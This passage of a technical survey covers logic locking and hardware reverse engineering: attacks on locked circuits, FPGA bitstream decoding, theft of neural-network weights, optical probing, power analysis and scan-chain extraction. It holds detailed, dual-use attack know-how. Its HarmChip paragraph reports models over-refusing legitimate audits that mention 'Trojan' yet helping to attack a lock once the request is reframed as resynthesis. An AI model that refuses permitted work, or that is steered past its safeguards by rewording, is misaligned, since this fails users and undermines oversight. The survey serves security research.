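The attack does worse where key gates are packed closely together, because most of the surrounding gates are then locked too. *DECOR* uses a randomised algorithm to weaken the link between circuit and key, and reports that this reduces the accuracy of machine-learning attacks to around 50%. It was not among the seven locks in the INSIGHT tests. TRLL appeared to resist OMLA just as well, until an attack that framed the prediction task differently had more success.

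### Encrypting the gates

Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, argue that locks leak because designers add key gates to a finished circuit as an afterthought. Their scheme, from December 2025, uses a cipher to scramble the circuit's own gates:

1. The designer rewrites the circuit with only NAND and NOR gates and represents each gate as a bit.
2. The designer encrypts these bits with AES, turns the result back into NAND and NOR gates, and leaves the wiring as it was. This encrypted circuit computes the wrong function. Nobody needs the AES key again.
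3. The designer builds a correction circuit that outputs 1 whenever the encrypted circuit is wrong. An XOR of the two outputs gives the original function.
4. For each output, two multiplexers choose between the plain and inverted versions of the two circuits' outputs. Their two key bits form part of the secret key.

The toy circuit can consist of three NAND gates, written as 000 if 0 stands for NAND and 1 for NOR. If the encrypted bits are 101, the gates become NOR, NAND and NOR, and the encrypted circuit computes (a OR b) AND c.

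| a | b | c | Encrypted circuit | Correction circuit | XOR of the two | XOR with one of them inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Karn and colleagues tested the scheme on 13 standard circuits with keys of 44 to 2,890 bits. OMLA did no better than guessing. MuxLink, which was given the encrypted and correction circuits separately to make its task easier, usually scored close to 50% but reached about 70% on some larger circuits. The scheme was also good at hiding what a circuit does. A graph neural network that identifies circuits scored 72% on unprotected designs, 60% with TRLL and 26% with the new scheme.

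SCOPE, with extra rounds of synthesis, found only about 32% of the key bits. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing because undecided bits count as wrong. When SCOPE did decide, it was right about half the time, so guessing the rest at random would bring the total to about 50%.

The larger problem is that a wrong key leaves each output either always right or always inverted. As the last column of the table shows, inverting one of the two circuits inverts the final output for every input. If both are inverted, the errors cancel and the output is right. An attacker can therefore set every key bit to 0 and use one correct input-output pair to find which outputs to invert, however long the key is.

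The researchers left attacks that use a working chip for future work and suggested that the links between key bits might make the circuit hard for a SAT solver. The algebra suggests that these links would make it easier, at least unless the designer adds a second lock.

### Language models on both sides

*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews several systems that use language models to lock circuits. GLLaMoR uses a model to find the most important points in a netlist. Hector adds a loop that checks whether the locked circuit still works and attacks it with a SAT solver. LockForge turns a research paper about a lock into a program that applies the lock.

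These tools help designers, but LockForge could also help attackers. An attacker who wants to relock a circuit for training data needs a program that applies the same lock. Mankali and colleagues had to write their own versions of TroMUX and RGLock because no public code existed. Hector's SAT test covers only attackers with a working chip, so a lock that passes could still leak its key through its structure.

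Knechtel and colleagues also describe HarmChip, a test of whether language models refuse harmful hardware requests. Models refused legitimate security audits that contained words such as "Trojan", but helped attack a lock when the request described the task as resynthesis to improve power and area. The language-model agents mentioned earlier guessed some keys correctly, but an attacker could not have confirmed them.

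### Checking a key on neural hardware

An attacker on neural hardware can often check a guessed key without the original design or a working chip. A general accelerator multiplies and adds, so the correct outputs are known. An attacker who recognises a locked block as a multiplier can simulate it with a candidate key and see whether 3 times 5 gives 15. The attacker could also calculate all the answers that a query attack needs, or replace the block with an ordinary multiplier. A custom activation circuit would be harder to check this way.

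If the network's weights are part of the circuit, the attacker can test candidate keys on labelled examples. Suppose a ten-class image classifier is 90% accurate with the right key and guesses at random with a wrong one. The right key has a 93% chance of classifying at least eight of ten images correctly, while a wrong key has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance. If an attack has left 20 bits undecided, ten images are therefore enough to rule out nearly all of the roughly one million candidates.

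Many wrong keys do less damage than that, and telling 90% accuracy from 89% could take hundreds or thousands of images, but an attacker may not care about such a small difference. If accuracy improves as each wrong bit is corrected, the attacker can also start from the predicted key and change one bit at a time. Goldstein and colleagues' search raised accuracy this way even from a random key, and a key with 115 of 128 bits right should be a much better starting point.

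Labels are still less useful to an attacker than a working chip. A label gives the true class of an image, while a chip gives the answer that the circuit produces with the right key, including its mistakes. The SAT attack rules out every key that disagrees with even one answer. If it used ten labels in place of the chip's answers, and the classifier were 90% accurate, it would rule out the right key about 65% of the time. The attacker therefore has to score keys by accuracy instead of requiring them to match every label.

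Labelled examples are easy to get for common tasks, and under LLA's threat model the attacker already has a small share of the training data. An "oracle-less" attacker on neural hardware therefore usually has no working chip but still has some feedback.

Labels matter even more for model locks such as HPNN. The circuit that flips a neuron's sign is the same whether the key bit is 0 or 1, so OMLA could not predict the bit from it. An attacker with labelled data could instead treat the unknown signs as adjustable numbers and train them, much as Li and colleagues did using a device's outputs.

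SnapShot, MuxLink, INSIGHT and the 2025 encryption scheme were tested on standard benchmark circuits, processors, cipher circuits and similar designs, none of which was a neural accelerator. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic circuits. The 16-bit multiplier c6288, which slowed the SAT attack's solver, was the easiest of the seven ISCAS-85 circuits for both SAIL (93.75%) and SnapShot (96.87%). Sisejkovic and colleagues attribute this to its regular structure, in which added gates stand out.

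Mankali and colleagues also locked the adders in an image-blurring circuit with a 16-bit key. INSIGHT recovered 15 of the bits, and the resulting circuit produced an image similar to the correct one. A neural network might also tolerate an error of that size.

An accelerator is even more regular than a multiplier, because it repeats the same multiply-and-add unit many times. If the designer locks only some of the units, an attacker can compare them with the unlocked ones. The topology-guided attack from 2019 uses this comparison on ordinary circuits. Its inventors recommend locking either every copy of a repeated function or only functions that occur once. In an accelerator, the first option means adding key gates to every unit in the grid, and the second leaves the multipliers unlocked.

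## Recovering and reading the netlist of an FPGA

Most attacks on locked circuits start from a netlist. To recover and read the netlist of an FPGA design, an attacker must obtain the bitstream, convert it into gates and wires, and work out what the gates do. A program can do the conversion once someone has documented the bitstream format. One research team took months to work out what the gates did in a chip with about 5,000 gates.

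### From configuration bits to gates

*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. It divides FPGA reverse engineering into four steps: learning the format of the configuration file, obtaining the file, removing any encryption, and converting the bits into logic and wiring.

Vendors often publish the outer structure of a bitstream, such as its commands and checksums, but rarely say which bit configures which part of the chip. However, they supply the software that writes bitstreams, so anyone can produce many examples to compare. Suppose a researcher makes a design with a single two-input LUT set to 0, 0, 0, 1 (an AND gate), then changes it to 0, 1, 1, 0 (an XOR gate). Apart from checksums, the two bitstreams should differ in three bits, which must belong to that LUT. Changing one entry of the truth table at a time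 shows which bit is which. Rerouting a wire identifies the bits that control the switches. An FPGA repeats the same blocks many times, so a pattern found in one block often predicts the others.

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a memory chip on the board. An attacker can read that memory, tap the connection between the chip and the FPGA, or look for the configuration file in a firmware update.

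The bitstream may be encrypted. Klix and colleagues reviewed vendors' documents for 46 FPGA families and found eight that offer no bitstream encryption, mostly older or cheaper ones. Researchers have published attacks on the encryption of 14 others. Designers have to turn on encryption where it is available, and nobody knows how often they do.

Converting the bitstream to a netlist is mostly mechanical. The bits of a LUT are its truth table, so they give its logic function directly. A program recovers the wiring by starting at the output of one element and following the switches that are on, segment by segment, until it reaches the inputs of others. Some settings are ambiguous because an unused component can look the same as one with default settings. In those cases, the program has to check what surrounds the component.

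Some methods analyze the bitstream without recovering the netlist. Chen and Liu (2020), in *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method*, turned bitstreams into images and trained a neural network to detect known blocks in them. An attacker could use this to learn that a device contains a particular kind of circuit, but not how the circuit is connected.

### Imaging an ASIC

An ASIC has no configuration file to copy, so an attacker without access to the layout has to photograph the chip. A laboratory dissolves the plastic package with acid, then strips the chip one layer at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and picks out the transistors, the wires and the connections between layers. It then matches groups of transistors to known gates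 and traces the wires between them.

The process destroys the chip, and a speck of dust or uneven etching can hide a wire, so Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result needs several samples. The equipment can cost millions of dollars. Published research also lags well behind manufacturing. Only four of the papers they reviewed deal with chips made at 22 nanometres (introduced around 2012) or below, and none covers the newer type of transistor introduced around 2022.

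How realistic some threat models are depends partly on how the attacker gets the netlist. A dishonest foundry already has the layout and needs no microscope. The attacker in *UNSAIL*, who buys a chip and takes it apart, would need a very good laboratory if the chip were a recent neural accelerator. Governments and specialised companies may be able to do more than they publish.

None of this applies to an FPGA, however advanced its manufacturing process, because the attacker never has to look inside the chip. The recovered netlist can also be exact. Klix and colleagues point out that this makes an FPGA easier to analyse as well as to copy, because a single wrong connection can spoil a simulation.

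### Perfect scores on small circuits

Several researchers report that they have recovered a bitstream format completely. The review compares these reports with the researchers' test circuits. The table gives six of the review's 16 entries.

| Year | FPGA family | Test circuits | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Virtex-5 | A "medium-sized design" | 80% of switches in one type of block, 14% in another |
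| 2013 | Spartan-II to Virtex-5 | A JPEG encoder and signal-processing designs | 91–97% of logic elements, 89–96% of switches |
| 2018 | Artix-7 | One full adder | 100%, by implication |
| 2019 | Spartan-6 | Standard test circuits, AES and small processors | 100% |
| 2020 | Spartan-3 | A 64-bit shift register | 88% |
| 2021 | Artix-7 | A 3-bit adder | 100% |

A 3-bit adder fits in a few LUTs, so recovering it correctly is almost no evidence that the method can handle the memory blocks, multipliers and other special parts of an FPGA, which neural accelerators use heavily. The 2019 result is more convincing because its test circuits were larger and more varied.

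Scores slightly below 100% can also be worse than they look. If a program identifies 95% of switches correctly and its errors are independent, it will recover a connection that passes through five switches correctly only 77% of the time.

Fourteen of the 16 studies used chips from AMD, which now owns Xilinx. Many relied on ISE, a design tool that let researchers control each element separately but has been obsolete since 2013. Its successor, Vivado, gives less control, especially over wiring, so some of the methods don't work on newer chips. Intel's FPGAs have received little attention.

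Other researchers can check very little of this work. Only two of the 23 FPGA papers came with a reference implementation. Across all 187 papers, Karadağ and colleagues found 30 published artefacts (tools, images or other materials) and obtained at least part of 25. All 20 tools among them ran, though only six ran without adjustments. They reproduced the key results of seven. Most of the failures came from missing test data or scoring software, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. One of the seven was the iPhone study by Klix and colleagues, which shares several authors with the review.

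For two groups of FPGAs, working software supports the assumption that an attacker has the netlist. Project IceStorm documents Lattice's iCE40 chips, and Project X-Ray documents Xilinx's 7-series. The review calls these open-source projects the only usable tools of their kind, although neither is complete. There is much less public evidence for other FPGAs.

A designer should probably make the assumption anyway. Every customer who buys a given FPGA relies on the same secret format and has the software needed to work it out. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, such a format is a poor secret to depend on.

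### The chip behind the iPhone's home button

The iPhone 7 contains a small Lattice FPGA that Apple calls Maggie. Klix and colleagues learned from patents, firmware and leaked circuit-board drawings that it controls the Taptic Engine, a motor that vibrates to imitate the click of a button. They wanted to recover the control algorithm, which none of these sources described in detail.

Recovering the netlist was the easy part, because Apple ships the bitstream in the phone's publicly available firmware and this FPGA family has no encryption. The researchers extended IceStorm's documentation and wrote a converter, which produced a netlist of 5,046 gates: 3,241 LUTs, 1,342 flip-flops (which store one bit each), 422 carry gates, 18 memory blocks, four multiplier units and 19 other elements. Gaps in the documentation left 36 wires without a start or an end, which the researchers repaired by hand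 once they understood the surrounding circuit.

The next step was word-level reconstruction, which means working out which single-bit gates and wires together handle one number. Software first simplified the netlist by removing buffers and duplicate gates and splitting complicated LUTs into multiplexers and simple gates, which left 5,496 gates.

Adders were a good place to start because they are easy to recognise. An adder passes a carry from each bit to the next, and FPGAs have dedicated carry gates for this. The software looked for chains of these gates, added the logic around them, and used a solver to prove that the resulting circuit computed, for example, A + B. The chain also shows the order of the bits, since the carry travels from the lowest to the highest. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) had proposed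 a similar use of carry chains.

A tool called DANA then grouped flip-flops into registers by finding those that share control signals and exchange data with the same neighbouring registers. Another program grouped multiplexers controlled by the same signal. The bit order of one component could then be inferred from that of another connected to it. For example, if a known adder feeds an unknown register, the register's bits take the order of the adder's.

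| Part of the netlist | Structures | Gates | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 35 | 692 | Automatically |
| Registers | 118 | 1,342 | Automatically |
| Multiplexers | 160 | 1,217 | Automatically |
| Other logic that handles data | – | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | – | 631 | By hand |
| Not assigned | – | 926 | – |

Software classified 59% of the gates, and people classified another 24%. The researchers recovered the bit order for 605 of 843 groups of wires.

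The automatic methods failed on the control logic, which determines what the circuit does at each moment. Existing tools often look for small groups of gates connected in loops, but in Maggie one such group contained more than 5,000 gates. The researchers could not always separate one controller from another, even by hand.

They got around this by watching the circuit run. They built a small board that fitted between the chip and the phone, and recorded the signals on the chip's pins while the phone was in use. They then fed the recording into a simulation of the netlist, where they could read any wire at any moment without putting a probe inside the chip. This meant they only had to follow the states that occurred, rather than work out every state the controllers could reach.

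The four multiplier units did almost all the calculation. Each unit multiplied two 16-bit numbers and added the product to a running total, while multiplexers changed its inputs from step to step. For each step, the researchers traced where the inputs came from and wrote an equation. They turned the equations into a Python program and checked its results against the recorded outputs.

The reverse engineers still didn't understand what the program was for, so they gave it to a signal-processing expert. The program turned out to be a feedback controller, which estimates the position and speed of the motor's moving part and corrects its movement. The team recovered the complete chain of calculations, including the exact filter and control constants, but withheld the constants to protect Apple's design.

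The project took months. The researchers spent much of that time writing tools that didn't exist, and many weeks studying simulations by hand.

### Using the tools on other circuits

The team turned its methods into general tools, so a second project would be quicker. One tool traces a value backwards through the simulation and generates the equations automatically. Repeating the extraction of Maggie's algorithm with this tool took days instead of weeks.

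The researchers tested the tools on six open-source designs, each built for both Lattice and Xilinx FPGAs. Xilinx's LUTs have six inputs instead of four, which was too many for the original method of splitting them. The new version uses a synthesis program to rewrite the logic with simple gates and multiplexers. The table gives the Xilinx results. "Ordered words" is the share of multi-bit groups for which the tools found a bit order.

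| Design | Gates | Non-storage logic identified as arithmetic | Ordered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex processor | 6,233 | 1% | 89% |
| Icicle processor | 2,947 | 5% | 87% |
| Simple RISC-V processor | 2,739 | 7% | 91% |
| Edge detector for images | 6,983 | 77% | 90% |
| 64-point Fourier transform | 4,089 | 27% | 97% |
| SHA-256 hash function | 4,399 | 27% | 97% |

On average across the benchmarks, the tools found an order for 86% of the words, and 97% of the orders that the researchers could check were right. The tools also proved the function of 94% of the carry chains. The percentages for processors are low mostly because processors contain little arithmetic.

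None of the six designs is a neural network. The edge detector is probably the closest, since it also slides small filters over an image. The tools identified more of its logic than of any other design's.

The researchers then recovered the algorithm of a signal filter with 1,044 gates from its netlist, using only the general tools. The software assigned more than 95% of the gates, with every bit order correct, and the work took a few days. An expert identified the circuit from the recovered program without knowing beforehand what it was. Because the original design was public, the researchers could confirm the result, which was not possible in the iPhone study.

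*LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) improves on DANA's grouping of flip-flops into registers by also using the position of each flip-flop, since design software tends to place the bits of a register close together. On nine ASIC designs, the average score rose from 0.858 to 0.951, where 1 means that the groups match the designer's registers exactly. An FPGA's bitstream also fixes the position of every flip-flop, so an attacker on an FPGA has a similar clue.

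Language-model agents now do much of the work that people once had to do. The system in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* cuts a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of one group of related flip-flops. Agents rewrite the pieces in parallel, and the system keeps only the rewrites that a formal checker proves equivalent to the original gates. Cutting the netlist in other ways, even into pieces of similar size, did not work.

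The system succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. To count as a success, the result had to be proven equivalent and remove more than 60% of the netlist's basic logic operators. With the cheapest model, a typical run cost less than a dollar. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, about the size of Maggie, though only one run in four succeeded. Recall of published code doesn't explain the results, because the system also recovered an altered version of a public design. When given the whole netlist, one model could recover only the original version of that design.

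Rearranging the gates may no longer be much of a defence. Klix and colleagues (2024) recommended hiding word-level structures from automated tools, but the agent system still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on netlists that had been disguised without changing their function. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that disguising a circuit had no measurable effect on how well agents found or repaired faults in it. They had only four to ten valid runs for each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

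### How close anyone has come to a neural accelerator

No one appears to have published the recovery of a complete neural accelerator from a bitstream, and none of the test circuits in the review's comparison of bitstream studies is such an accelerator. There are, however, several partial results.

Zhou and colleagues designed a small accelerator for the softmax function, with about 1,900 gates. They removed all the internal names from its chip layout and gave the file to Claude Opus 5.5. In under ten minutes, the model extracted a netlist, found and fixed an error in its extraction, and wrote a readable hardware description. The description matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 clock cycles, including every value from the circuit's built-in exponential table.

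The table is relevant because its constants are stored in logic, as weights can be. But softmax is only one step of a network and has no trained weights. The model also started from a clean layout file, which a foundry would have but a chip buyer would not.

The agents that rewrite netlists piece by piece also recovered a 570-gate multiply-and-add unit in the only reported run. Since an accelerator repeats this unit many times, an attacker would need to understand it only once.

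*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild a circuit without any netlist, by setting its input pins and watching its outputs. Four of the 18 circuits were machine-learning accelerators. Six AI models each had up to six hours per attempt, and 102 of 648 attempts passed every hidden test. Given a description of the pins, GPT-6-Astra correctly rebuilt an attention engine for transformers in all three attempts. The original engine has about 256,000 standard cells, roughly 50 times Maggie's gate count.

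That result qualifies the earlier point that no known method can efficiently search for a circuit that fits a chip's outputs. The point still holds in general, but an agent that recognises the kind of circuit doesn't have to search blindly. Whenever an agent passed all the tests without pin descriptions, it had identified at least the class of circuit. The tests covered a finite number of inputs, and the agents may have remembered some of the designs, which are all open source.

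The machine-learning circuits in the benchmark are all general accelerators, so the rebuilt versions also contain no trained network. A thief who wants a particular model has to find its weights, and whether a netlist helps depends on where the designer put them.

### Weights in the wiring

A thief who only wants a second working device may not need to read the netlist, because copying an unencrypted bitstream to another FPGA of the same type gives an identical circuit, weights included. The thief must read the netlist to run the network on a different type of hardware, change it, or craft inputs that fool it.

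The example neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) from two inputs of two bits each. If the designer has stored its outputs in LUTs, the attacker can read all 16 from the bitstream. Three of them give the bias and both weights. With both inputs at 0, the output is 1, which is the bias. Raising x₁ to 1 gives 4, so the first weight is 3. Raising x₂ to 1 as well gives 2, so the second weight is −2.

The attacker can find the bit order in the same way. Starting from zero, one of x₁'s two wires raises the output by 3 and the other raises it by 6. The wire with twice the effect must carry the higher bit.

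If the neuron is a set of adders instead, the attacker can simulate it and, once they have found the right wires, set the inputs of any layer and read its sums before the ReLU. For a layer with 784 inputs, one run with every input at 0 gives all the biases, and another 784 runs, each with a single input at 1, give all the weights. Without access to the internal sums, Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries for a network with that many inputs. The simulation gives the rounded weights that the chip uses, not the more precise ones from training, but this makes little difference to a thief.

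Size is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. 小俣's unlocked FPGA network uses at most about 8,000 LUTs, within the range of the circuits that Klix and colleagues analysed. The image classifiers that Soegeng and colleagues built from LUTs use 80 to 215 times as many LUTs as Maggie, but their netlists should be easier to read than a processor's because, where each output bit of a neuron fits in one LUT, the connections between LUTs largely follow those between neurons. Optimisation during synthesis would make this pattern less clear, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

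### Weights in memory

When the bitstream stores the weights in the chip's memory blocks, as in hls4ml's resource-saving setting, an attacker who can decode those blocks doesn't have to analyse any arithmetic. The attacker still has to find out how many bits each weight has and which neuron uses it.

This is much like the problem with Maggie, where a few shared multipliers performed a long sequence of operations. An analyst can work out the sequence from the counters and multiplexers that choose the numbers at each step. Neural networks should be easier in one respect, because a simple image classifier usually performs the same steps for every picture, whereas Maggie's sequence depended on data and commands from the phone. Simulating the classifier with a single picture could therefore reveal the whole sequence.

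When the weights come from outside the FPGA, the netlist still shows their bit width, the order in which the circuit fetches them and whether it decrypts them on arrival. An attacker who can read the external memory needs this information to interpret its contents.

Details read from the netlist also help with physical attacks. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) notes that side-channel attacks on FPGA accelerators depend strongly on knowing the architecture. Its attack uses measurements to try to recover the number format of accelerators made with a tool called FINN. Someone with the netlist could read that format from the widths of the multipliers and registers.

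### Keys inside and outside the bitstream

If a designer locks an FPGA circuit but writes the key into the source code as a constant, the synthesis tool may remove the lock. Suppose the toy circuit (a AND b) OR c has an XOR key gate whose key bit is fixed at 0. Because XOR with 0 changes nothing, the tool deletes the gate. The bitstream then contains a three-input LUT that computes the original function, and an attacker who converts the bitstream to a netlist might never notice that the circuit had been locked.

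The designer can tell the tool to keep the key gates and store the key in registers or a memory block. The bitstream then has to include the key as the initial value of that storage. An attacker can trace the wires back from the key gates to where the key is stored and read it.

If the key comes from somewhere else, the attacker has a locked netlist, the starting point for the SAT attack and key prediction. With a sign lock such as HPNN, the attacker is even better off if the weights are built into the circuit, because the netlist then supplies everything except one sign per locked neuron. The attack by Li and colleagues could start from this netlist as it does from published weights, so an owner gains little by not publishing the weights.

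An attacker can also use the netlist to find out which neurons are protected. If the list LLA's controller uses to determine when to activate the lock is part of the circuit or its stored data, the attacker can read it. A design that relies on hidden positions for security, as in *SNNGX*, would also have to keep that list outside the bitstream.

If a separate security chip sends the key unencrypted to the FPGA over the circuit board, an attacker could capture it by recording the signals on the FPGA's pins. Klix and colleagues recorded all the signals they needed from Maggie this way. The designer can encrypt the connection, but the FPGA then needs a second key to decrypt the first, and that second key must not be in the bitstream either.

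A key generated from a PUF inside the FPGA never crosses the circuit board. The PUF also hinders simulation, because the netlist doesn't determine what the PUF will output on a particular chip. Klix and colleagues therefore suggest building PUFs into both the control logic and the data-handling logic of sensitive designs.

Even then, the netlist shows which wires carry the key while the device is running. If the FPGA accepts an altered bitstream, an attacker who owns the device could leave the PUF as it is, connect those wires to an output pin and read the key. To prevent this, the FPGA has to reject any bitstream that the design's owner didn't sign. Encrypting the bitstream is not enough, because researchers have altered some encrypted bitstreams without decrypting them.

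## Physical measurement and the assumption that the key cannot be read

An FPGA that rejects unsigned bitstreams stops an attacker from reconfiguring it to output its key, but the attacker can still measure the chip while it runs. Almost every scheme so far assumes a tamper-proof memory that nobody can read. Even if that memory is perfect, the chip has to take the key out to use it.

### Where the key is kept and where it is used

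Rahman, Tajik and colleagues (2020), in *The Key is Left under the Mat*, reviewed the places where a chip can keep its key.

| Storage | What holds the key | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flash or EEPROM | Electric charge trapped in transistors | Hard to read directly |
| Fuses | Tiny links that the owner burns once | Visible under an electron microscope |
| Battery-backed memory | Memory cells that a battery keeps powered | Readable with a laser that heats the cells |
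| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | Manufacturing variations | Vulnerable to optical techniques |

A separate security chip can have better storage, but it must send the key to the main chip.

When a locked chip starts, it normally copies the key from memory into registers that feed the key gates. The key stays in those registers while the chip is running. A key from a PUF ends up in the same kind of register. If the key decrypts weights, the decrypted weights are a second target, and a thief who reads them no longer needs the key.

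### Reading registers with a laser

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and many modern packages mount the chip upside down, with at most a heat sink covering its back. In optical probing, a microscope shines a laser through the back of the chip and measures the reflection, which varies slightly with the voltage on each transistor. Filtering the reflection for one frequency gives a map of everything on the chip that switches at that frequency.

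A key register normally doesn't switch, because its value stays the same. Rahman and colleagues made it switch by repeatedly resetting the chip. A register that holds a 1 changes from 0 to 1 after every reset, so it appears on the map at the reset frequency, while a register that holds a 0 never changes and does not appear. A second map, at the clock frequency, shows where the registers are.

To find the registers that held the key, the researchers compared a run with every input at 0 to a run with every input at 1. The data registers changed between the runs, while the key registers did not.

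The researchers tested this on a 28-nanometre FPGA without removing any of its packaging. The first circuit had an 8-bit key. Nine registers stayed constant, and a further measurement showed that the ninth produced the reset signal. The second was a standard test circuit with 596 gates and a 32-bit key. They recovered both keys. They estimate that an attacker without the layout would need the microscope for at most eight working days. At about $300 an hour, including an operator, the microscope would cost less than $20,000.

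The experiment shows that an attacker can read key registers on a real chip, but the circuits were small and the researchers had built them. A commercial chip has many other registers whose values don't depend on the inputs, such as those for configuration settings, and testing more input patterns would not rule all of them out as key registers. A chip can also count its restarts and erase the key after too many. Rahman and colleagues reply that an attacker with the layout could disable the counter with an ion beam.

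An attacker without the layout also doesn't know which register feeds which key gate. The researchers consider the lock compromised anyway, but a 128-bit key with 64 ones has about 2.4 × 10^37 possible arrangements, so knowing the values without their order still leaves about 124 bits to find. A foundry has the layout and can trace the wires. On an FPGA, a decoded bitstream gives the position and wiring of every register, which should also let an attacker match registers to key gates.

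A designer can remove the key registers and wire the memory directly to the key gates, but the gates then carry the key. Rahman, Dipu and Mehta (2021) propose protecting logic cells with "concealing gates" and report high resistance to optical probing in simulations and experiments. In *Optical side channel attacks through chip backside*, Tajik argues that designers should never rely on physical attacks being too complex.

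### Finding a key from power use

Measuring power is much cheaper than optical probing. A chip's power use depends slightly on which of its bits switch. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the chip's power use for many inputs, and each recording is called a trace. The attacker then guesses a few key bits, calculates what one internal bit would have been for each input, and sorts the traces into two groups by that bit. The groups have different average power if the guess is right, but similar averages if it is wrong, because a wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random.

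*Logic Locking With Provable Security Against Power Analysis Attacks* describes power analysis attacks on two older locks, with success rates of 45% and 35% for 64-bit keys. It also presents a proof that any lock that resists the SAT attack also resists power analysis. This is plausible because such a lock almost never changes the circuit's output, so the predicted output is nearly the same for every key.

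Riadi, Bruguier and colleagues (2024), in *Power Analysis Attack Against post-SAT Logic Locking schemes*, avoided this obstacle by predicting a bit inside the lock instead of at the output. They attacked SFLL-HD0, a version of stripped-functionality locking whose comparator checks the input against the key. Part of the comparator checks four input bits against four key bits, so those key bits have only 16 possible values. A 64-bit key has 16 such groups, so the attacker tests 256 guesses instead of 2^64.

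The researchers used 4,000 random inputs for each group. About 250 of them should match any given guess, but that part of the comparator switches on only for inputs that match the right guess. The attack recovered every bit from a comparator on its own and more than 88% of the key bits from complete circuits. However, the power traces came from simulation software, so they contained no measurement noise.

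A lock built from a cipher can also inherit the cipher's weaknesses. LoPher hides a circuit inside the rounds of a block cipher, in the hope of gaining the cipher's security. Basu Roy, Knechtel and colleagues (2024) found that many of LoPher's keys are equivalent, which leaves fewer to search. They then attacked it with power analysis, a standard way to break unprotected ciphers, and a few thousand traces were enough for every ISCAS-85 test circuit. They also outline a simple countermeasure.

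None of these experiments used a keyed neural network, but several of the schemes look vulnerable. In HPNN, the attacker knows the published weights and the input, so they can calculate a first-layer neuron's sum and need to test only two guesses for its key bit. In NN-Lock, the attacker would need to test 256 guesses for each key byte.

### Breaking bitstream encryption

An FPGA with bitstream encryption keeps a key in fuses or battery-backed memory, and a built-in circuit uses it to decrypt the configuration file (the bitstream) at start-up. An attacker can try to get either the key or the decrypted bitstream. University of Florida's *Optical Inspection Applications* (2021) describes a 2017 attack that used optical probing to read the decrypted bitstream as it left the decryption circuit of a 28-nanometre Xilinx Kintex-7. The chip needed no preparation, and the attackers did not have to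 break the cipher or read the key memory.

Other researchers had already recovered keys from several older FPGA families by measuring power during decryption. Some newer families limit how much data each key decrypts, which leaves an attacker with fewer useful traces.

Exploiting Starbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2020, requires no physical measurement. Xilinx's 7-series chips, which include the Kintex-7, act on commands in an encrypted bitstream before they finish checking that it is authentic. An attacker can therefore alter the bitstream so that the chip reveals the decrypted contents. The decryption circuit is fixed in silicon, so Xilinx could not repair chips it had already sold.

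More than half of the FPGA families that Klix and colleagues reviewed have encryption with no published attack, but that may only mean nobody has tried to break it. A fix in a new family doesn't protect products that contain an old one, and industrial devices often stay in use for many years.

### Reading neurons through the test wiring

An attacker who can measure a chip may not need a key, because the network's weights affect what happens inside the chip. Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, consider a company that tests chips for the manufacturer and can stop a calculation partway to read the registers through the scan chain. They assume the company can see only the outputs of the ReLU units, not the weights.

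Suppose the tester can read the output of the neuron 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Output | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 5 | The neuron is active |
| 3, 1 | 8 | The first weight is 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | The second weight is 3 − 5 = −2 |

The bias is 5 − 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1. With three readings, the tester recovers the neuron's weights and bias, including the signs and scale, which are hard to find from the network's final output. For deeper layers, the tester uses the weights already recovered to calculate inputs that activate the next neuron.

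Potluri and Aysu report that their method needed 26.5 times fewer queries on average than the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, and was about 220 times more accurate. However, Carlini's attacker had less access, seeing only the network's outputs. The method also assumes 64-bit numbers, while many chips use eight bits or fewer. At that lower precision, small changes would be hidden, although the tester could take larger steps.

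This access would defeat several locks. A ReLU output directly shows which side of a neuron is active, so it reveals HPNN's key bit. The same access might give an attacker the shuffled values needed to work out LLA's ordering.

Manufacturers can disable the scan chain after testing, but its wiring remains on the chip. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024) extracted sensitive data by probing scan chains optically. They describe a trade-off between making a chip easy to test and making it physically secure.

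### Power sensors on the same chip

Some power attacks require no physical access. Two customers who share an FPGA also share its power supply. One of them can build a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose output keeps flipping. When the other customer's circuit draws more current, the voltage drops and the oscillator slows down, so counting its flips gives a rough measure of that circuit's power use.

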